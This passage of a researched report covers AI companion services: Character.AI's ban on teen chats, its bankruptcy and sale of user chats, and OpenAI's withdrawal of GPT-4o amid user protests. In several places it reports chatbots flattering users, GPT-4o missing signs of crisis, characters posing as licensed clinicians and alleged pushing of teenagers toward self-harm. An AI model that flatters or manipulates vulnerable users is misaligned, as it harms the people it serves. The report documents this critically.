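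Many teenagers were upset, and for some the loss was large. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, does not count under-18s separately, but it estimated that American visitors to Character.AI came 26 times a month on average from August to October 2025. They stayed for 18 minutes each time, or nearly eight hours a month. ChatGPT's visitors spent about an hour and 20 minutes a month on its site. Just over half of Character.AI's visitors were aged 18 to 24, twice the share on ChatGPT.

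To "help minimize disruption", the company gave some of its heaviest young users a few extra weeks of hour-long chats with characters they already knew. Unlike Replika's legacy access, this extension had an end date. It went to users who were probably among the most attached, which makes sense as a way to soften the loss, but less so if long conversations were what put teenagers at risk.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had come to depend on its characters. "Suddenly" is a little harsh, since the company gave 27 days' notice and a shrinking daily chat allowance, while Luka had given Replika's users no notice. Jain also objected that the features that encourage dependence remained in place for adults, which is harder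 to answer because people do not stop being vulnerable when they turn 18.

The teenagers' protests did not change the rule. The teenagers had little to bargain with, and their parents, plaintiffs' lawyers, state governments and federal regulators had reasons to want the ban. The company also expected some teenagers to leave, so it learned nothing new when they threatened to.

### Who the ban reached

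Character.AI offered teenagers a replacement called Stories, in which they choose characters and a scenario and follow a plot through set choices. This removes most of the relationship, because the teenager no longer has a character to confide in at any hour. The format does not settle what the fiction may contain, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on January 8, alleges that Stories still showed under-18s explicit and romantic relationships and violence.

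Kentucky also alleges that in practice the ban applied only to users who reported being under 18, and that children could still reach open-ended chat by giving a false date of birth. Character.AI says that it uses age assurance, and the complaint does not measure how often that system fails. If Kentucky is right, a teenager who passes for an adult escapes the ban and also gets the adult model, which is looser than the one made for teenagers. The ban's coverage therefore depended on software that the company had only just introduced.

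That same January, Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The settlements ended those cases without a verdict on whether the company was responsible. It still faced lawsuits from Kentucky and from Pennsylvania, which sued because characters on the site had claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

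Kentucky's complaint names Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, as well as the company. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release because of unresolved safety concerns. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. Kentucky presents this as evidence that the founders understood the risk and accepted it. The remark could also be ordinary startup talk, but it does show that Character.AI owed its early lead partly to releasing the kind of product Google would not.

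The company kept adding safeguards in 2026. According to Giella, it announced more support for users who mentioned self-harm or suicide, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way for users to block one another.

### The revolt over Pipsqueak 2

Adults could still use open chat, but in the spring of 2026 many of them protested against Pipsqueak 2, the new default model, and the advertising, usage limits, content restrictions and age checks that came with it. The company was also heavily promoting a feature that animates characters in video. One user told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized" and tended to narrate action while contributing little dialogue.

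The reaction was fierce, even for these communities. Employees opened a thread for feedback on the model and received about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. Users started or filled at least five forums for protest or for finding alternatives, with names such as CharacterAIRevolution and CharacteraiResistance. The reporter had never seen a group of users so uniformly upset. Popular posts on the main forum included "Anybody else quitting?" and "I'm no longer addicted, I guess".

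A thousand comments can't show how many people left a service with millions of users. The revolt is also poor evidence about safety rules, because only the content restrictions and age checks were safety measures. The advertisements and usage limits were about money, and the new model probably was too. Consistent with this, the company's later court filings listed savings from moving its models to cheaper processors and from adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of continuing to build its own foundation models.

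### What the company earned and spent

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The next day, its new chief executive, Colin Adams, submitted a sworn declaration about its finances. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the declaration.

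Adams is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the firm the company proposed as its financial adviser, and took over after Disney hired the previous chief executive. The declaration's explanations warrant caution because Adams was mostly explaining other people's decisions, and the company wanted the court to approve a quick sale. The figures deserve more trust because Adams gave them under oath and creditors had good reason to check them.

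The table's income figures come from Rijo. Its computing figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays them from 404 Media's reading of the declaration. "Compute" means the cost of the processors that train and run the models.

| Millions of dollars a month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 13.8 | 10.0 | 7.0 (January to August) |
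| Subscriptions | 0.6 (January) | | 2.8 (August) |
| Advertising | none | 0.5 (July) | 2.5 (August) |

In August 2026, the company took in $5.3 million and had an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million, so it must have spent between $13.3 million and $14.3 million. Compute made up 45% of its costs. If that share held in August, then

0.45 × 13.3 = 6.0 and 0.45 × 14.3 = 6.4.

Compute alone would have cost $6.0 million to $6.4 million, at least $0.7 million more than the company's income, before wages and legal fees. Compute's share of costs might have been somewhat different that month, but it would still have cost more than the company's income as long as that share was above 40%.

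A second calculation doesn't use the 45% figure. The company spent $56.1 million on compute from January to August. Its monthly income peaked at $5.3 million, so it can't have earned more than $42.4 million in those eight months.

The gap had been far wider before the ban. In January 2024, nine months before Garcia sued, Character.AI had many enthusiastic users and few restrictions on teenagers, but almost no income. Subscriptions brought in $0.6 million that month, while compute cost an average of $13.8 million a month that year.

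### Twenty million users or twelve

Adams put the number of monthly users at about 12 million worldwide. Kentucky's complaint, filed nine months earlier, gives a figure of over 20 million. If both figures were right and counted the same thing, Character.AI had lost about 40% of its users, and the ban on teenagers' chats would be an obvious possible cause.

The two figures may not be comparable. Kentucky took its number from a September 2025 article on a statistics website, while Adams presumably had access to the company's own records. Outsiders usually estimate audiences from web traffic, and these estimates are easy to misread. Kentucky states in its complaint that over 180 million people visit the site each month, but Jones gives a Similarweb figure of 184 million visits, so Kentucky probably mistook visits for people.

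Rijo points out that Adams does not specify whether the 12 million figure dates from before or after the ban. The declaration also refers to "tens of millions of users", and another filing gives a total of about 163 million current and past users. These numbers can all be correct if they cover different groups, such as everyone who ever registered and everyone who logged in during a given month.

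Even if the site did lose 8 million monthly users, the ban is unlikely to explain the whole loss. For that, minors would have had to make up 40% of the audience, and all of them would have had to leave, although they could still use Stories. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), people registered as minors hold 2.1 million of the more than 21 million American accounts, or about 10%. The true share was surely higher because some children gave a false age, and it may have been higher still among monthly users, but it would have to be about four times the registered share to account for the loss.

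Adams also stated that active users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on the service. Similarweb's figures imply about 16 minutes a day for American visitors to the website. The app may account for much of the difference, since people who install it probably chat more, or the company may average only the days when a user chats. The larger number makes the audience look more valuable to a buyer.

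### What the filings support

The company has explained its bankruptcy slightly differently to users and to the court. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), a notice to users, it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application quoted by Bot Mutiny, it put its high costs first and added "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* summarises the company's account as one of high development costs and puts its debts at more than $50 million. Because the notice lists legal and regulatory problems first, it could give users the impression that the safety rules were to blame, which the court papers support much less.

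**Compute costs** are the best-supported explanation for the bankruptcy. The company was losing heavily on its models before the lawsuits and the ban, and it was still losing money on them after halving the monthly bill. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) interprets the filings as an admission that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

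A rough calculation supports Koebler's view. Salaries and benefits cost $19.7 million from January to August, or about $2.5 million a month. Adding this to August's compute costs gives $8.4 million to $8.9 million. Even without its other expenses, such as lawyers, settlements, age checks and marketing, the company would have lost more than $3 million that month.

Legal costs may have mattered more for their effect on investors. Character.AI had always depended on outside funding. Its compute bill for 2024 was about $166 million, more than the $150 million it had raised the year before. In August 2024 it announced a licensing agreement with Google and new funding. Koebler argues, in Bot Mutiny's summary, that large AI companies can survive big losses if they keep raising cash or have profits from advertising. According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators frightened investors away from Character.AI.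 Many employees also left because they doubted that the company would last.

The legal trouble probably affected when the company ran out of money, though it did not cause the losses. Its effect is separate from that of the safety rules, because the families sued over what characters had written to children before the ban, when the company's controls were weaker. If the suits drove investors away, stricter rules introduced earlier might have kept the company going longer. Those rules might also have slowed the growth that attracted investors.

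The loss of minors is not visible in the income figures, as total revenue peaked in August 2026, nine months after the ban took effect. Revenue, particularly from advertising, could have been higher with teenagers on the site, but serving them also cost money. Dividing August's figures by 12 million users gives revenue of 44 cents per user and compute costs of at least 50 cents. If teenagers were like the average user, the company saved more on compute than it lost in revenue when one of them stopped chatting. They may well have lost the company more money than the average user did, since they were less likely to subscribe. The comparison is crude, because some compute spending goes to training models and does not fall when a user leaves.

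Subscription and advertising revenue were both higher after the spring revolt than in 2025, although a worse product should have reduced revenue too. Adams credits the subscription growth to marketing and other efforts. Some of it may have come from irritated users, since by mid-May only subscribers could use Soft Launch. A company can increase its income for a while by annoying people who have not yet left, so the August figures don't prove that the product was healthy, but they do rule out a sudden collapse in income caused by the revolt.

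The growth of the wider market gives critics of the restrictions a better argument. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Character.AI's subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, so its share of that spending was at most about 6%, a small share for one of the best-known services. Its long-standing filter on sexual content may be one reason, because many customers wanted something the company refused to sell. But the company also gave away most of its product for years and was slow to add other sources of revenue, introducing subscriptions, then advertising, and in-app purchases only in early 2026. The filings don't show how much each cause mattered, and none of them has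 much to do with the ban on minors.

### The sale

Disney made the first offer in the bankruptcy, a year after its complaint about Disney characters on the site. It offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and planned to hire most of the company's staff, but it did not want to run the app. Character.AI warned users that the platform would close unless another buyer came forward.

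Within days, a coalition of 40 state attorneys general asked the court to impose nine conditions on any sale to protect children and consumers (Minnesota Attorney General, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the company's 48-page draft sale contract included none of them. The court could still add them to an order approving a sale.

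On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million for the app from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware the day before. The package included the chat histories of American users, along with their internet addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given people it flagged. Some of those chats are about suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and some are sexual conversations with children.

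The coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general, filed an objection on November 23, arguing that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data to someone else without telling users or the court. Character.AI had promised users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The coalition also objected that nobody outside the company knew who was behind the bid. It asked the court to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder and to keep children's chats out of any sale.

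The judge gave the states part of what they wanted, letting the opening bid stand on condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. After the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million. According to The News International (2026), the cash portion was $24.7 million, which would cover roughly three months of losses at August's rate. Disney got its licence for $20 million. Together the two bids come to about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued the company in 2023.

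The terms of the winning bid exclude the accounts and data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement on the result. This goes further than the 2025 ban, which let teenagers keep their accounts and use Stories. But the company can exclude only the minors it knows about, so weak age checks put minors' privacy at risk as well as their safety. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult and the checks never caught it, their chats would be transferred with everyone else's.

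In the same statement, the company denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer. It argued that chat histories had to move with the platform so that adults could keep using their accounts and characters. Many users would presumably want this, since losing their history is among companion users' greatest fears. The states' objection is still reasonable, because a new owner could also use the chats for purposes other than running the service. A contract could forbid those other uses while still letting the service continue.

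The sale also makes the future of the ban on open-ended chat for minors uncertain. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but the terms the states criticised in November required it to hire only Character.AI's top lawyer, while Disney planned to hire most of the other employees. The buyer may well recruit its own team. If it doesn't, the ban could fail even if its wording stays the same, because nobody would maintain the age checks and filters that enforce it.

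The Delaware court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8. According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), the court had not yet ruled as of December 6, and the states were still pressing for protections. The company expects to complete the sales around December 31 if the court approves them. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete its purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

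## ChatGPT users who treated it as a companion

Only a small minority of ChatGPT users are looking for a companion, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a lot of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations indicating heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The estimate was also 0.15% for conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) converts the suicide figure to a number of people, and the attached group is about the same size, roughly half of all the users Replika reported in 2023. These are rough estimates, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect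 and measure.

### Why GPT-4o was a safety problem

The protests centred on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as complacent and people-pleasing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Flattery is unhelpful to people who want an honest opinion, and it can endanger users who are delusional or suicidal.

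Researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their conversations also had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

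In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. By October the company faced accusations that ChatGPT had led teenagers and adults to harm themselves or others, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* noted.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that in the company's own tests, GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies, flattered users less and was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The 25% figure is relative, so it doesn't show how often either model failed. But the results do mean that when OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, it was knowingly offering customers a model it considered less safe.

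### The August 2025 withdrawal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users who saw the model as a friend were unlikely to take this as a joke. Petitions and testimonials appeared within hours, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

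*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the most detailed study of those days. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user whose companion was called Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a huge blow.

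*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, quotes people in both languages who missed GPT-4o's warmth. Some English comments were about GPT-5's uneven performance instead.

Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these separate grievances into a collective protest. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also invoked rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief and betrayal showed no clear difference between the two groups. Of the 31 posts that used the strongest language, such as "forced", 16 (51.6%) invoked rights.

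This is suggestive, but the two measures partly overlap, because someone who complains about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, so the study is better evidence of how committed protesters argued than of how ChatGPT's users felt.

Luka took seven weeks to offer Replika users their old models back, while OpenAI took days. One likely reason is that attached users weren't the only ones unhappy with GPT-5. Many other customers disliked its router, the software that decides which of several models should answer, and Fortune (2025) covered that backlash separately. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the reversal to subscribers who needed more time to move creative work, as well as those who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Restoring GPT-4o was also easy because OpenAI was still running it for outside developers.

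By limiting access to subscribers, OpenAI could satisfy the customers who were able to cancel a paid plan, but paying does not make a person less vulnerable to flattery.

### Routing emotional conversations

OpenAI soon limited the access it had restored. On September 2, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected." Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they followed its safety rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

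The announcement gave signs of acute distress as its example of what would trigger a switch between models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a broader trigger in late September, after what he called strong reactions from GPT-4o users. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics." The system decided separately for each message, and ChatGPT would identify the active model if the user asked.

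A subscriber could therefore select GPT-4o, confide in it, and get a reply from a different model without notice. Companion users often chose GPT-4o for emotional conversations, but the router sent those to another model and kept GPT-4o for small talk. AI Dungeon's 2021 compromise, by contrast, sent text that failed OpenAI's filter to a model with looser rules.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that 27,560 contained a specific demand. In about 21% of these, users opposed interventions in GPT-4o's behaviour, such as routing, safety mechanisms or other restrictions. Users argued in 39% of the posts opposing interventions that no other model was an adequate replacement, and in 30% they praised GPT-4o's style and the quality of its answers.

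OpenAI had a good argument for intervening in a crisis. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, sent identical scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They used 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, each ten messages long, and ran each one five times per model. An automated judge then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. These were some of the average scores:

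| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those on the other two measures were. The gap could be much larger at critical moments. When a child began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

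Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their data don't establish this. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, so a difference would be hard to detect. The rubric measured how well the models recognised and validated feelings, whereas a user might miss other qualities, such as a model's humour or rhythm. The tests also used a short generic instruction instead of ChatGPT's own settings and a person's accumulated history. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, so it may behave differently from the models that answered rerouted messages.

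GPT-5-mini also scored worse than GPT-4o on unsafe advice, and was more willing to give advice that the researchers thought should come from a professional. In a scenario about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68. This partly supports people who said the old model was better for them, although that model was worse at recognising danger.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) reports that the company updated its default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cutting responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. TechBriefly reports that OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the safety tests it runs on new models. The added test may last longer than any router, because another model with GPT-4o's faults would be less likely to pass OpenAI's checks.

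That December, OpenAI stopped automatically routing harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The change seems to have been about cost, and it doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned routing for people in distress.

OpenAI later worked on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages. In an undated post on context in sensitive conversations, it describes "safety summaries" for cases of possible self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's internal tests, people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. If users outside the company respond the same way, the summaries should provoke much less anger than a visible change of model.

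### The promise of erotica

Many adults also wanted sexual content. OpenAI's written rules were already looser than users' experience suggested. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version of the company's rules for model behaviour, shows that the rules barred sexual content involving minors without exception but allowed erotica in appropriate contexts. A campaign post on OpenAI's community forum complained about the mismatch under the title "The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No."

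On October 14, 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. He wrote that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) questioned whether OpenAI could keep ChatGPT safe after such a change, when the company was already under scrutiny for its effects on users. 404 Media linked the announcement to reports that OpenAI was losing money.

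ChatGPT's adult mode did not arrive in December, and OpenAI moved it to the first quarter of 2026. By March 9 the company had delayed it again, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* said OpenAI wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now" but still believed in treating adults like adults.

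Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. TechSpot reported that OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app Sora. The Financial Times instead attributed the decision to objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Both explanations may be true, since a controversial feature is easy to drop when a company is cutting projects. The Financial Times report is also better evidence of investor pressure than any available for Replika or Character.AI.

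OpenAI had not revived the plan by the autumn. In September, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 21 to October 30 list flashcards, credit scores and virtual clothes fittings, but no adult mode.

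OpenAI has built part of the age-assurance system that was supposed to make adult content possible. By January 2026 it was using software in most markets to predict which users were under 18, and described this as a step towards a version for adults. Adults have had to accept the age checks without getting the freedom OpenAI promised.

### The final retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It gave users 15 days' notice this time and acknowledged that some would find the loss frustrating. It argued that newer models had warmer personalities and more creative ability, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

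OpenAI's 0.1% figure makes demand for GPT-4o look smaller than it was. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% is 100,000. The figure also seems to count everyone, including free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had a plan that included it, the same number of people would be 2% of those who had the option. A daily count also leaves out people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week. Even with these adjustments, its users would still be a small minority.

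Users revolted despite the notice. Posting under #keep4o rose quickly after the announcement and peaked around the retirement, above the level of August 2025. The two weeks gave people time to organise, and may also have given them time to say goodbye.

By then the campaign was about more than GPT-4o. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42% wanted to keep or regain the model. About 13% objected to portrayals of GPT-4o users as addicted or deluded, and only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had antagonised users by calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match what its developers intended, and by hoping that it would die soon.

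Wu's figures measure what the campaigners emphasised, but not how many users agreed with them. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which wrote about ten each. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted the posts into categories. A person has checked only a sample of 200 posts, and only for the reasons people gave, not yet for their demands.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to build their own versions of the model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers, but on February 17 it withdrew the developer version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed copy still available was from November 2024, so it lacked the later changes that many users had come to know.

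OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time. People who had needed GPT-4o for work had had six months to adapt, and those still objecting, mainly its most devoted users, were probably easier to refuse. The lawsuits and the company's published safety comparisons had also made another restoration harder to defend. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned neither and attributed the retirement to low use and better replacements.

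### What users kept

OpenAI gave users several things after August 2025, and the ones that applied to everybody have done better than the exceptions:

| Concession | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o for paying users | Ended after about six months |
| Erotica for verified adults | Never launched; on indefinite hold since March 2026 |
| Warmer default personality, with controls for tone | Added to newer models with no announced end date |
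| Fewer refusals and caveats | Became an aim for ChatGPT's most widely used model |

OpenAI credits feedback from GPT-4o users with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to its *Model release notes*, OpenAI made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational in January 2026, and users could adjust its warmth or choose another style. In March, again in response to feedback, OpenAI promised fewer dead ends and unnecessary caveats (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). These changes can make a product more popular with everyone, and OpenAI can make them without maintaining an old model.

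They do not give anyone a particular companion back. A user who left GPT-4o for GPT-5.1 had to move again within a month, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Organisations get only a little longer, because they can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI now treats legacy access as a way to help customers move, so users cannot count on keeping a favourite model for years.

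Making ChatGPT warmer may also bring back some of the old risk. OpenAI is counting on being able to offer a friendly tone without flattery or unhealthy reliance, but the users who choose more warmth may be the ones most likely to become dependent on it.

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction for minors. It added principles for under-18s to its rules in December 2025 and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), that version must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, and OpenAI automatically enrols anyone it identifies as under 18.

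In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) sees the teen version of ChatGPT as an admission of guilt. He argues that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful, can switch the harmful features off, and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. The teen version does show that OpenAI considers simulated affection too risky for children. It doesn't follow that adults should lose it too, since the law and most people let adults take risks they would not allow a child.

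Elgan also assumes OpenAI can remove these features whenever it likes. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in October 2026, testers at Common Sense Media found that safeguards OpenAI had announced for teenagers were not working as promised. The teenagers' version of ChatGPT has the strictest written rules, but OpenAI has yet to enforce them reliably.

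## Where users went and what rules they found there

Users of other apps had looked for replacements before GPT-4o users tried to rebuild their lost model. Since 2021, people unhappy with AI Dungeon, Replika or Character.AI have had three main alternatives. They can join a rival that advertises fewer limits, such as NovelAI, Chai, Nomi or Kindroid. They can use a front end, such as Janitor AI or SillyTavern, which provides a chat window for a model they choose. Or they can run an open-weight model, such as Pygmalion, on their own computers with a program such as KoboldAI.

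These options put different people in charge of the rules. A rival company can change its policy at any time, and its suppliers may force it to. Someone using a front end has to follow the rules of both the site and the company that runs the connected model. Nobody can tighten the rules of a model that a user has already downloaded, but the user has to provide the hardware to run it.

Character.AI has no official export tool, and rebuilding a character elsewhere by hand takes an estimated 15 to 30 minutes, according to a mid-2026 ranking of alternatives in Riverfront Times, a St. Louis publication. The rebuilt character has the old name, description and greeting, but a different model writes its lines. *Technically Love* found that Reddit users who complained about the rules often asked for or recommended a service with looser ones. It also reports that several had abandoned one platform,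 partly because they could not reach anyone at the company, but had not given up on AI companions.

### NovelAI after AI Dungeon

NovelAI started within days of AI Dungeon's April 2021 filter. Its founders had a working prototype two days after joining forces, according to a case study by CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied its processors. An open test version followed on June 16. Players could load their old stories and carry on writing.

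The new service ran on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which NovelAI trained further on novels and short stories. No model supplier could read what customers wrote or cut off access. An early listing on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, promised "unprecedented levels of freedom".

NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes almost the same promise in 2026. The company still trains its own models and has designed its storage so that employees cannot read saved stories. The user's browser encrypts each story before sending it to NovelAI's servers, and anyone who resets a forgotten password loses the stories stored there. As with AI Dungeon, the model must receive readable text, which NovelAI says it does not store or log.

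This design limits how NovelAI could enforce any rule about private text. Software could check a passage while the model is processing it, but staff could not go back through a customer's stories the way Latitude's moderators did in 2021. To do that, NovelAI would have to rebuild its storage and break its best-known promise.

NovelAI is less independent in other areas. It rents machines from CoreWeave and needs a payment company to collect subscriptions, and in 2026 it was moving customers to a new provider. But it doesn't need Apple's or Google's approval for a phone app, because customers use the website. The main new restriction it explains in its FAQ is a usage limit on the latest image model for subscribers to the most expensive plan, because that model costs more than twice as much to run as the previous one.

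### Janitor AI and its suppliers

Janitor AI came under pressure from a supplier much sooner. Jan Zoltkowski, a software developer, created it at a hackathon and launched it on June 1, 2023, four months after Replika removed sexual roleplay. By Zoltkowski's count, reported in Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023), it had a million users in 17 days and about 3 million by September. Users told Semafor that most mainstream services, including Character.AI, did not allow sexual conversations. But the article attributes the site's sudden popularity to TikTok videos and Reddit posts, so many of its users may never have used another service.

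Janitor AI had some rules from the start. Users said they could discuss almost anything except minors, hate speech and a few other subjects. OpenAI, whose model powered the characters, had stricter rules, and in July it sent the site a cease-and-desist letter. Janitor AI lost access to the model less than two months after launch.

Some users then connected the site to their own OpenAI developer accounts, which cost up to 12 cents per 750 words of output. This also made each user responsible for following OpenAI's ban on erotic chat, and OpenAI closed some of their accounts. In a later essay for The Information, Zoltkowski wrote that the ban on Janitor AI "quietly disappeared" after a few months.

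The dispute persuaded Zoltkowski to build a model based on an open-source one. He told Semafor that he was training it on conversations he had picked from the millions on the site. Users who had left another service because its staff might read their chats would have had reason to object to this.

By May 2026, Janitor AI had 2.5 million daily users, according to Forbes' *Three Dudes Run The Biggest AI Romantic Fantasy Site For Women* (2026). Only a small part of their activity seems to go through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. CodeSOTA's *Janitor AI* (2026) lists 2.3 million requests from the site in 30 days that summer, which is about 77,000 a day, or one for every 33 daily users. The rest of the activity must use the site's own model or reach other models without OpenRouter.

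Janitor AI still allows sex between adults, but it has tightened its rules on minors. An older version of its *Content Guidelines* already banned every character under 18, even in innocent stories, and warned that violations could lead to account closure depending on their severity. The current rules also cover personas, the characters users play themselves. Users who create or use an underage persona, or whom the site reasonably suspects of being under 18, face immediate and permanent account closure.

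Janitor AI's rules on child characters are stricter than AI Dungeon's, which ban only sexual exploitation. As written, Janitor AI's rules bar any character under 18, so they would prohibit even the scenes of a mother saying goodbye to her children that AI Dungeon's filter blocked by mistake. A broad ban is simpler to enforce on a site known for sexual roleplay, since moderators don't have to decide whether a child character is there for an innocent reason, but it also rules out a lot of ordinary family fiction.

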